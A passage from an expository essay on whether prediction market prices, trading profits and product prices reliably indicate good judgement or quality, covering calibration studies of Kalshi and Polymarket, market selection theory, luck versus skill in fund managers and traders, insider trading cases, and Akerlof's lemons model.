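Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, recording each contract's final price and, where possible, its price on each of the ten days before. Prices predicted outcomes well overall, and more accurately as closing approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often, a pattern known as the *favourite–longshot bias*. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At such low prices, a small error in the probability causes a large percentage loss. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is off by two percentage points, and its buyers lose on average 40% of their stake before fees.

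This bias appeared in both lightly and heavily traded markets. It was weaker in political markets than in the sample as a whole, and not statistically significant there, which seems to conflict with Le's findings. One likely reason is that Bürgi and colleagues counted each recorded price once, whereas Le gave more weight to large trades in estimating his slopes. When Le counted all trades equally, his slopes for political markets fell by 0.33 on average.

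The choice of weighting can turn an average loss on longshots into a gain. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) studied 588 million trades on Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% when all the money was pooled, although the margin of error included zero. They lost 6% when each contract had equal weight, but gained 4% when related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, were grouped by event and each event had equal weight. Longshots did worst in events with many contracts, so a few big events can produce a bias that is missing from most of the others.

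Averages over time can hide errors too. In Le's table, sports prices look well calibrated except a month or more before closing. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, divided 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey more finely by time. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated through the middle of a game but badly calibrated in the last ten minutes, when ice hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. Bets that several teams would all win also cost more than the separate prices implied, even when those prices were accurate.

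### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual matches. Suppose home teams win 50 of 100 matches. Anna gives every home team a 50% chance. Ben gives 50 of them a 90% chance, and 45 of those win. He gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of those win. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts distinguish likely winners from likely losers.

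The *Brier score* captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. Anna scores 0.25 and Ben scores 0.09. The score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

*Resolution* measures how far the forecasts separate events that are likely from events that are not. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the events happen overall, so it is the same for anyone forecasting the same events. Le's figures for Kalshi show how far calibration and resolution can come apart:

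| Subject | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Finance | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Sport | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

Political prices were the worst calibrated but the most informative. Close matches may be harder to predict than many elections, so more informative prices don't necessarily mean that political traders are better forecasters than sports traders. Comparing the skill of different methods requires forecasts of the same events from each method.

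### Markets against economists and polls

Banks and economists also publish forecasts of economic announcements, so market prices can be compared with them. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi with several of these forecasts. About 150 days before a meeting of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Kalshi's average error on interest rates was very similar to that of professionals surveyed by the New York Fed. On the day before every meeting since 2022, the outcome that Kalshi prices made most likely was correct, a statistically significant improvement on the futures contracts that investors use to bet on rates. Kalshi was more accurate than Bloomberg's survey of economists for headline inflation, but the errors were almost the same for unemployment and for inflation without food and energy.

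Kalshi's perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. Katz told Fortune that much of Kalshi's advantage came from one meeting in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a percentage point and other forecasters were divided. Angelo reported in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (2026) that this was the only time in the period that the other forecasters were wrong. Kalshi has a clearer advantage in speed, because its prices change within minutes of news, while the survey comes out about every six weeks.

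Researchers disagree more about the 2024 US elections. In *Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. They reported that on the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that limits stakes, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

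Kalshi's head of media relations told DL News that the study was based on a misunderstanding of prediction markets, and that the right test was calibration, on which Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate". He had a point about the percentages, because the likelier side on a perfectly calibrated exchange would win 67% of the time if every contract were priced at 67 cents, and 98% of the time if every contract were priced at 2 cents. The ranking of the exchanges may therefore reflect which questions each one listed. But his defence of Kalshi is weak for politics, where the average gap between price and frequency in Le's data was about 12 percentage points, compared with no more than about 2 for any other subject on Kalshi.

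Clinton replied that accuracy was not the main point. Contracts on the same outcome had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If Yes costs 55 cents on one exchange and No costs 40 on another, anyone can buy both for 95 cents and be sure of receiving $1. Such opportunities should disappear quickly if prices reflect all available information, but they were most common in the two weeks before the election. Fees, limits on stakes and the trouble of moving money between exchanges may explain why they lasted. Even so, two different prices for the same outcome cannot both be the best estimate of its probability.

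Crane and Strumpf reached a more favourable conclusion in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (October 2026), using trading data that Kalshi supplied. In the national race, four markets without tight limits on stakes had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt scored 0.219, and the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. In all seven battleground states, Kalshi also beat the models that published state forecasts, and it beat both *The Economist* and FiveThirtyEight across nineteen Senate races.

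The national result is one event, however many days of forecasts are scored. Because Trump won, whoever gave him the higher chance was bound to score better. A Brier score of 0.175 corresponds to a steady forecast of about 58% for Trump, and 0.25 to a forecast of 50%. One election cannot show which estimate was better. The seven battleground states add fewer than seven independent tests, because Trump won all of them and polling errors tend to be shared between states. Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* concluded from the same race that options on the S&P 500 index had forecast it better than polls or prediction markets, and that prediction markets tended to overestimate Trump's chances.

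The House of Representatives was an exception. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for these districts were more accurate, scoring 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better). This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since few people will study 24 local races to win a share of so little money.

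Crane and Strumpf's more original finding is that the politics of the most active Kalshi election traders' home areas did not predict which side they took. These traders, who each made more than 100 trades, accounted for 93% of the volume. Kalshi's election traders did not resemble the electorate, since 86% were men and half were under 30, and critics had said the prices could not be trusted for that reason. Most of the money came from areas that voted heavily against Trump, yet most of it backed Republicans. Traders do not have to be representative of the electorate, as poll respondents do, if the people moving most of the money are betting on what they expect rather than what they want.

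### Asking people instead

If prices contained everything traders knew, asking the same traders for their opinions would not improve the forecast. Dana and colleagues tested this with 535 volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. The volunteers traded on 113 questions about world events, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Before each order went through, they had to state how likely they thought the event was. The researchers could then compare prices with opinions from the same people, based on the same information.

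Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so the numbers are twice those above. Market prices scored 0.227, and a simple average of the stated opinions did worse, at 0.283. The researchers then improved the average with rules they had developed on earlier data:

- Using only the most recent fifth of the opinions brought it to 0.249.
- Giving more weight to people with a good record brought it to 0.217.
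- Pushing the result away from 50% brought it to 0.210.

The final score was slightly better than the market's, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Averaging prices with opinions also gave a score of 0.210, and this time the improvement over prices alone was statistically significant. The traders' stated opinions therefore contained information that the prices did not.

The result does not show that polls can replace markets. The volunteers could see the market price when they gave their opinions, so those opinions already reflected some of the market's information. The market also did not involve real money. Volunteers who took part in enough questions received a $250 gift card however well they did, and competed only for status. A market with large stakes might have used more of the available information. Still, much of the market's advantage over a simple average came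 from giving more weight to recent opinions and accurate forecasters, which the researchers could do without a market.

Replication markets support the same conclusion. In these markets, researchers bet on whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. Colin Camerer and colleagues ran one in 2018 alongside repeats of 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen findings (62%) held up, and the average market price had implied that 63% would. Michael Gordon and colleagues later pooled 103 findings from four such projects. Prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings, and surveys of researchers' opinions were for 71%.

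These markets come closer than election betting to measuring the quality of work, because traders bet on whether a paper's main result is true. They show that other researchers can often spot a weak result that the editors of a leading journal accepted. But somebody still had to repeat the experiments to settle the bets, and the organisers had to give the traders money to bet with.

### Which questions attract money?

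Traders on commercial exchanges bet their own money on questions they enjoy. An essay in Asterisk (2026) estimates that sport accounts for about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% on Polymarket. Its author, who set up Google's current internal prediction market and now runs a company selling AI forecasts, judged only 6,797 of about 194,000 markets potentially useful to anyone but the bettors. Someone else might judge usefulness differently, but would probably still find that only a small share of the markets qualified.

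Even among the useful markets, much of the money is traded on questions that already have good forecasts. Of the $1.25 billion traded in markets that help people interpret economic and political news, 85% was on US interest rates, which futures traders and economists already forecast. Markets lasting at least 90 days were more accurate when more money was traded, but the essay found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets.

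The exchanges have little reason to correct this. Kalshi earns fees from people who trade, while anyone can read its prices for free. A hospital might benefit greatly from a good forecast of infections, but the exchange earns nothing from that unless the hospital pays for the market or bets in it. Kalshi offered weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations in 2021. They attracted an average of $8,000 each, too little to repay an epidemiologist for much work, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them. One asked whether Germany would record more than 35,000 cases in the last week of December. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and Germany did record more than 35,000.

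## Does making money show good judgement?

The taunt "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" is very old. Aristotle says people mocked the philosopher Thales for his poverty, which they took as proof that philosophy was useless. One winter Thales worked out that the next olive harvest would be large. He paid small deposits to reserve all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios, and at harvest time he rented them out at whatever price he liked.

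In *If You're So Smart* (1990), Deirdre McCloskey asked the same question of her fellow economists, especially those who sell forecasts. Someone who knew that interest rates would fall next year could earn far more by betting on it than any client would pay for the forecast. If a forecaster sells it for the price of a newsletter, the client has reason to doubt that it is worth more.

McCloskey's argument works only for forecasts that people can bet on for large stakes. A historian or a children's doctor may have excellent judgement that no market will pay for. The argument also infers only a lack of profitable knowledge from a lack of wealth. People who admire a billionaire's judgement instead infer knowledge from wealth, which fails if there are other ways to get rich. Thales used one. Aristotle remarked that his method was to create a monopoly, and a monopoly on olive presses would probably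 have been profitable in an average year too.

The main theoretical argument for inferring judgement from wealth is *market selection*, the claim that trading moves wealth towards people with more accurate beliefs.

### How trading moves wealth to better forecasters

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, illustrate market selection with a simple model in which traders bet in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose Amir and Beth have $100 each and bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Amir believes the chance is 60%, and Beth believes it is 50%. In the first round Amir puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, while Beth puts $50 on each. A contract that pays $1 on heads then costs 55 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth. After one toss they have:

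| | Amir | Beth | Amir's wealth relative to Beth's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $109.09 | $90.91 | 1.2 times |
| Tails | $88.89 | $111.11 | 0.8 times |

Each later toss multiplies the ratio of Amir's wealth to Beth's by 1.2 for heads or 0.8 for tails, whatever the price. If 100 tosses give 60 heads and 40 tails, he ends up with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5 times as much as Beth, so the ratio has grown by about 2% per toss on average. He then owns 88% of the money, and the price of heads has risen to about 59 cents. Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a statistician's probabilities would if she started out unsure which trader was right and updated after each toss.

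But Beth is still richer after 100 rounds if the coin lands heads 55 times or fewer, which happens about 18% of the time. That chance falls below 1% only after more than 500 rounds. If Beth made a smaller error and believed the chance of heads was 58%, she would be ahead after 100 rounds about 46% of the time. Few people make hundreds of large, independent investments in a lifetime, so many of the worse forecasters could still end up richer even if market selection works as the model describes.

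Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a much more general result for *complete markets*, where people can trade on every possible event. In these markets, whether a trader keeps a share of total consumption in the long run depends only on her beliefs and patience, not on her attitude to risk. If everyone is equally patient, traders whose beliefs are further from the truth than somebody else's eventually lose almost everything. Readers who want the exact conditions may also want to read Massari (2013), *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*.

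The condition about patience matters a great deal. In the coin example, Beth's mistake costs her about 2% a round relative to Amir. But if Amir spends 5% of his wealth each round and Beth spends only 2%, her thrift gains her about 3% a round, which more than makes up for her mistake. She will eventually own nearly everything, and the price of heads will settle at the wrong value, near 50 cents.

It is also possible that no trader ends up with the wealth for good. If Beth believes the chance is 50% and a third trader, Carl, believes it is about 69.5%, their errors are equally costly. If only these two trade and they are equally patient, their fortunes will rise and fall with the coin tosses. Each will at times own almost everything, although neither is a better judge than the other. More generally, market selection in this model can only favour the most accurate of the beliefs that traders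 already hold, even if all of those beliefs are wrong.

Real markets are incomplete. Nobody can buy a contract on whether their own career will go well, or on most of the events that might affect a particular firm. Blume and Easley showed that market selection can fail when markets are incomplete. In one of their examples, a trader saves too much because she is overly optimistic, and she ends up dominating the market as a result.

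### Getting rich on wrong beliefs

Taking more risk can make an investor richer, just as saving more can. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues showed this in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), where a *noise trader* is someone who trades on mistaken beliefs. Suppose that shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than bank deposits on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. A fairly cautious investor who knows this (with a relative risk aversion of 4) should put about 31% of her money in shares. An equally cautious investor who wrongly thinks the variance is half as large will put in about 63%. The first investor's wealth will typically grow 1.4 percentage points a year faster than deposits, and the second's 2.3 points faster, so after 50 years the mistaken investor will typically be about 63% richer than the other.

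The careful investor has not judged badly. She wanted less risk and accepted slower growth to get it. The other investor took more risk than he would have chosen if he had understood it, though it usually did him no harm. The calculation assumes that investors like him are too few to affect prices. If they owned much of the market, their demand would push up share prices and reduce their future returns.

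People can also succeed without good judgement by happening to be in the right place. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still driving. None of them knew where the petrol was, though an observer might call them wise and far-sighted. Alchian thought that competition could select firms in the same way. Firms that happened to suit the conditions would survive, and economists could predict what those firms would look like without assuming that anyone had planned it. This is a defence of markets, since they may end up with efficient firms even if the owners are ignorant, but it also makes profit weaker evidence of an owner's good judgement.

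A bad forecast can make money on average. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecaster who believes the chance is 90% is further from the truth than the market is. But he pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average, so his average profit is 10 cents per contract. A forecaster can expect to profit from a single yes-or-no bet as long as his estimate is on the same side of the price as the true probability.

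The reverse can happen when there are more than two outcomes. In another of their examples, the forecaster and the market are both badly wrong, but the forecaster is less so:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Market price | 10 cents | 89 cents | 1 cent |
| Forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% |

If the forecaster bets only on the first outcome, which looks like the biggest bargain, he pays 10 cents for something worth 5 and loses money on average. Gu and colleagues proved that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can always expect to profit with a betting rule matched to the measure of accuracy, as long as the bets don't move the price much. For the Brier score, the rule is to bet on or against each outcome in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. In the example, most of the profit then comes from betting against the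 second outcome. Good forecasters who don't know such a rule may earn nothing from their skill. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard that turns AI systems' forecasts into bets, where every system lost money although several forecast better than the market.

### How many winners were lucky?

Suppose 10,000 people with no skill each try to predict ten coin flips. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so about ten people will have perfect records. If they were fund managers, they might use those records to raise money and write books about their methods.

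A perfect record is still some evidence of skill if skill exists. If 100 people who can call each flip correctly 70% of the time join the contest, about three of them will get all ten right. Skilled people will then make up roughly 22% of the perfect records, though they are only 1% of the players. Twenty correct calls in a row would be much stronger evidence, but we would expect at least one skilled player to manage it in only about 8% of such contests.

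In this example, a better record always means a higher chance of skill, but Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose that 5 of 100 new products will become hits. A rash forecaster reacts strongly to every rumour, predicts 40 hits and is right about 4. A careful forecaster predicts 2 and is right about 1. The rash forecaster found more of the hits, but he was wrong about 37 products, while the careful one was wrong about 5.

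Denrell and Fang found this pattern in laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. People who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall, and the forecaster with the most correct extreme predictions had the worst record. However, an investor who backs 40 products is not necessarily rash. If each costs $1 million to back and a hit returns $50 million, backing all 40 earns $160 million, while backing the careful forecaster's two earns $48 million. The investor would make the same profit whether he judged well, thinking that each product had a small chance of success, or badly, feeling sure that all 40 would succeed.

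In a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Chengwei Liu reached a similar conclusion about activities in which early success makes later success easier. For example, 1,000 people might work in a steady trade, where each of ten projects succeeds independently 60% of the time, and another 1,000 in a trade driven by reputation, where the first project has a 50% chance of success and the other nine repeat its result. About 500 people in the second trade will succeed all ten times, compared with about 6 in the first. About 215 people in the steady trade will succeed exactly seven times, while nobody in the other trade can. If the success rate of a first project reflects skill, someone with seven successes is therefore likely to be more skilled than someone with ten. In Denrell and Liu's experiments, people still tended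 to assume that the top performers were the most skilled.

This argument applies best to books, music and technology platforms, where popularity attracts more buyers. It does not show that the most successful people are usually bad at what they do. In a field where results depend mostly on skill and hardly at all on earlier results, the best performers are still usually the most skilled.

### Do fund managers have skill?

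Fund managers are a good test because they have long public records and researchers can compare their returns with the market's. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French studied American share funds from 1984 to 2006 in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010). They simulated thousands of alternative histories in which no fund had any skill, and checked whether the real funds' results were more spread out than luck would produce. Few funds did well enough to suggest that their managers had enough skill to cover their costs. Before costs, the best and worst funds showed some signs of real differences in skill.

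Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen objected to measuring skill by percentage returns. Suppose a manager with $100 million beats the market by 5%, earning $5 million more than the market would have. Investors notice and give her more money until she has $1 billion. She runs out of good ideas for investing it, so she now beats the market by only 1%, but that comes to $10 million. If she charges a 1% fee, her investors get exactly the market return. A researcher looking at their returns would find no skill, although she now beats the market by twice as many dollars as before.

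*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) measured skill by multiplying each fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the amount of money it managed. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between managers lasted for up to ten years. More than half the funds lost value by this measure, but the skilled managers controlled most of the money. Investors seem to have recognised skill, because managers who earned more in fees tended to add more value later.

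The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fama and French's results are a good reason for an ordinary investor to buy a cheap index fund, because even a skilled manager may keep the whole benefit of her skill. Berk and van Binsbergen's results suggest that a manager's income is some evidence of her ability. They do not show that everyone with a high income in finance is skilled, since most of the funds that lost value also charged fees.

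### Who makes money on Polymarket?

Polymarket's public records let researchers follow every account's bets, including those of people who lost and left. In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues analysed $13.76 billion of trades made by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. To separate skill from luck, they reran each account's history 10,000 times. Nechepurenko explains in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) that each rerun kept the same events, amounts, prices and times, but chose at random which side the account took in each event. An account passed the test if its real profit was higher than in at least 95% of the reruns.

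Two hypothetical bettors show how this test differs from ranking people by profit. The first bets $100 at even odds on each of ten events and wins nine, for a profit of $800. Only about 1% of random reruns would do as well, so this bettor passes. The second loses $10 on each of nine events and wins $10,000 on the tenth. This bettor makes far more money but fails, because half of all reruns would pick the right side of the one large bet and do at least as well.

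The real accounts divided as follows:

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of all gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners and market makers | under 3.5% | over 30% |
| Winners who did not pass the test | 29% | about 69% |
| Losers | about 68% | none |

Most of the money went to accounts whose profits the researchers could not distinguish from luck. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners passed the test. It also reports that about 60% of the winners classed as lucky lost money on a separate set of events. Of the accounts that passed on one set of events, 44% passed again on another, compared with about 10% of mutual fund managers.

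The last result is the best evidence that some traders have skill. About 3% of accounts passed the first time, which doesn't show skill by itself, because up to 5% could pass through luck alone. But if all of them had been lucky, only about one in twenty should have passed again. Calling the other winners "lucky" goes too far, because some may be good traders who have not placed enough bets to prove it.

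In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram concludes that a small informed minority makes the prices accurate and profits from everyone else's losses. Nechepurenko, who has developed his own detection method, accepts that the test finds lasting skill at picking the right side. But he points out that traders could do this in many ways, such as reading injury reports faster than other sports bettors, building better weather models or having a source inside a government. The results also combine sport, politics and cryptocurrency, so they do not show in which of these areas traders are skilled.

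Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits across 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. This concentration alone does not show skill, because some people bet far more than others. On Kalshi, Crane and Strumpf found that 0.2% of election traders accounted for 78.7% of the money traded. Traders with that large a share would collect much of the winnings even if they traded at random.

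How people placed their orders was more revealing. In Akey and colleagues' data, successful traders tended to use *limit orders*, which name a price and wait for somebody to accept it. Unsuccessful traders tended to use *market orders*, which immediately accept the best price on offer. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and a trader offers to buy Yes at 58 cents and to sell it at 62. Someone who buys from her with a market order pays 62 cents for something worth 60. She makes 2 cents on average, even if she knows no more about the event than the buyer does.

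People who continually offer to buy and sell in this way are called *market makers*. They mainly risk having their offer accepted by someone who knows more, as when a trader hears that a candidate has withdrawn and sells to the market maker at 58 cents before the offer can be cancelled. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, found that market makers can afford these losses because other traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. Market making is still risky. According to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), based on a discussion with three of Akey's co-authors, both the biggest winners and the biggest losers on Polymarket were market makers.

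Joshua Della Vedova went further in a 2026 paper subtitled *Execution, not Information*. According to Quantpedia's summary, *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, the more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had already moved. Someone who buys only contracts with a 95% chance of winning will almost always be right, but if she pays 95 cents for each one, she will earn nothing on average. Placing orders well is a skill that requires good judgement about risk and other traders' behaviour, but it gives no reason to trust a market maker's opinion about who will win an election.

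Researchers disagree about how long success lasts. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well in one month tended to do slightly better than others in the next, but warned that this might reflect who stays in the sample. Traders who start badly may give up, which would make those who remain look more consistent than the original group. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found much stronger persistence, but they divided events at random, so both halves of an account's record could come from the same months, when the same strategy happened to work.

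*Whether Is Not When* (2026) offers a stricter test because it compares earlier bets with later ones. It examined groups of Polymarket contracts with different deadlines, and measured profits from predicting whether something would happen separately from profits from predicting when. Among accounts with timing profits in at least five groups, an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill in timing, and almost none had skill in predicting whether the event would happen. Of the accounts identified as skilled in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% still had significant timing profits in the later half, compared with 9% of other accounts. Some accounts therefore seem to have skill, but most that look skilled in one period do not look skilled in the next.

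The skilled accounts' trades also did not help predict the date of an event once the current price was known. This fits poorly with the idea that skilled traders know things others don't, though the study covers only some of Polymarket's contracts. The skilled accounts may instead profit mainly from how they place orders, since they posted limit orders for 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for other accounts.

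Another problem with all these studies is that one person may have several accounts and several people may share one, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note about Polymarket data. Someone who bets on opposite sides of an election from two accounts is certain to have a winning one, and can show it to potential followers without mentioning the other.

### Profits from inside information

People can make money from a bet without good judgement if they already know the outcome. On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation planned in secret since at least early December. In April, the US Department of Justice charged an army sergeant with using classified information to make about $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades in the week before the operation. He had allegedly helped to plan it. If the charge is true, he profited because he knew about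 the plan. A trader who studied every public source and concluded that an attack was unlikely may have shown better judgement and still lost money.

The skill test used by Gómez-Cram and colleagues cannot find people like this, because an account cannot pass it with a single bet. The test classed three suspicious accounts in the Maduro markets as lucky. The researchers therefore searched separately for accounts that opened within a week before an event, bet only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. They found 1,950 such accounts, with a median profit of about $2,758.

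Nechepurenko warns that many of the flagged accounts may belong to innocent people. A newcomer might join during an exciting election, win one bet and never return. The researchers found that the flagged accounts' bets predicted outcomes, but this is weak evidence of inside knowledge, because accounts were flagged only if they made a profit, which excluded newcomers who behaved the same way and lost.

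The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at groups of bets instead of individual accounts. In markets on military action, longshot bets won 52% of the time. Longshots should lose far more often than they win if their prices are roughly accurate, so this win rate is hard to explain by luck, although a few large events could account for many of the bets.

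Traders with no inside knowledge can then profit from what the insiders know. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's later analysis, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, found that accounts that behaved like insiders bet first on major military events and earned the highest returns on their stakes. Large traders and automated programs followed, probably after seeing the bets in Polymarket's public records, and took most of the total profit. Akey and colleagues, who studied the most successful accounts in detail, thought insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest fortunes on the exchange.

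## Do buyers pay for good work when they cannot tell it from bad?

Insiders profit by knowing more than the people they bet against, and used-car sellers often have the same advantage over buyers. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) analysed how this difference in knowledge can affect a market. His main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

### Akerlof's model

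Suppose the used cars in a town are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. If buyers could see how good each car was, every owner could sell, and the average sale would create $500 of value. But only the owner knows how good a car is, so all the cars sell at the same price.

At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than *p* to them. The cars on offer therefore run evenly from 0 to *p*, and the average one is worth *p*/2 to its owner. To a buyer it is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so nobody buys. Lowering the price to what buyers would pay does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them:

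| Price | Average worth to owners of the cars on offer | Average worth to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | $750 | $1,125 |
| $1,125 | $562.50 | $843.75 |

Buyers always fall 25% short of the price, so trade collapses completely.

The market fails because the owners of good cars know their cars are good and keep them. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value any car at the average of $1,000, buyers would value it at $1,500, and any price in between would suit both.

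Whether trade stops completely also depends on what the cars are worth. If the worst car is worth $500 to its owner instead of nothing, cars can sell at $1,500. The cars for sale are then worth between $500 and $1,500 to their owners, and the average one is worth $1,500 to a buyer. But the owners of the best third of the cars still keep them. This milder result is probably more common than a market with no trade.

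Akerlof's buyers guess the average quality correctly and refuse to pay more than it is worth, so they are not fooled as the buyers of Product B were. But they cannot judge any particular car by its price, and an owner who has looked after hers gets no more for it than one who hasn't. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to offer something worse.

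George Akerlof thought the model in "The Market for 'Lemons'" explained why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. A higher premium drives away the healthiest customers, which raises the average cost of those who remain. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. The gap fits the model but does not prove it, since employers provided much of the insurance and older people were less likely to have a job.

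Akerlof also listed ways markets limit the damage, including guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. Merchants who can recognise quality may help too. A dealer who can tell that a car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer can earn up to $500 by buying and reselling it, provided buyers trust his word.

### How closely does price follow tested quality?

Most shoppers know more than Akerlof's car buyers, because they can read reviews, return faulty goods and remember which brands disappointed them. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* tests competing products under the same conditions, so researchers can check whether the more expensive ones score better. They usually do, but not by much. Gerard Tellis and Birger Wernerfelt reviewed the research in 1987 and found an average correlation of 0.27 between price and quality, which matches the figure NIST gave for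 the 1970s.

If price and score have a correlation of 0.27, the more expensive of two products picked at random from the same category has about a 59% chance of having the higher score. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The 59% comes from the formula ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation, and assumes that prices and scores follow a normal distribution.

*Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (1996) compared prices and quality scores for nearly 200 products. Price followed quality more closely where there was more room for one brand to be clearly better than another, and less closely for innovative products and convenience goods. This may be because buyers have had little time to learn about new products and have little reason to study cheap ones.

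Price can also predict quality better in one part of the price range than in another, which an average correlation does not show. De Langhe, van Osselaer and colleagues, in *Fooled by Heteroscedastic Randomness* (2014), found a correlation of 0.34 between the prices of laundry detergents and their *Consumer Reports* scores. The cheap detergents were reliably poor but the expensive ones varied widely, so buyers could infer more about quality from a low price than from a high one. For Italian sparkling wines rated by the magazine *Wine Enthusiast*, the correlation was 0.60. The expensive wines were reliably good, while the cheap ones could be good or bad.

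Buyers tend to overestimate how well price indicates quality. Experience seems to help. *The price-perceived quality relationship*, which pooled studies published from 1989 to 2006, found that price had less influence on people who already knew the product.

*Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) found that Amazon ratings predicted *Consumer Reports* test scores less well than price did, even though the ratings come from people who have used the product. The study covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. Of two products, the one with the higher average rating had the higher test score only 57% of the time. Shoppers still relied heavily on the average rating, even when it came from very few people.

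One of several objections to the study came from Winer and Fader, who argued in *Objective vs. Online Ratings* (2016) that the low correlation was statistically unsurprising. If all the smoke alarms in a shop are about equally good, for example, small errors may lead two accurate measures to rank them differently. The ratings would then be less to blame, but no more useful to someone choosing between the alarms. Köcher and Köcher later replicated the low correlation in *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (2018).

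*Consumer Reports* may also leave out things that buyers reasonably care about, such as how comfortable a helmet is. But if user ratings captured a product's overall value better than the tests did, they should predict its resale price. According to CU Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), user ratings did not predict resale prices.

Price affects the ratings buyers give. De Langhe and colleagues found that among products with the same test score, expensive ones and those from premium brands tended to get higher ratings. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* reports on more recent research in which buyers rated expensive products more harshly because they had expected more. Both effects could be real. Gneezy, Gneezy and Lauga (2014) experimented at a winery and proposed that a high price raises expectations,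 which makes people like a good wine more and a poor wine less.

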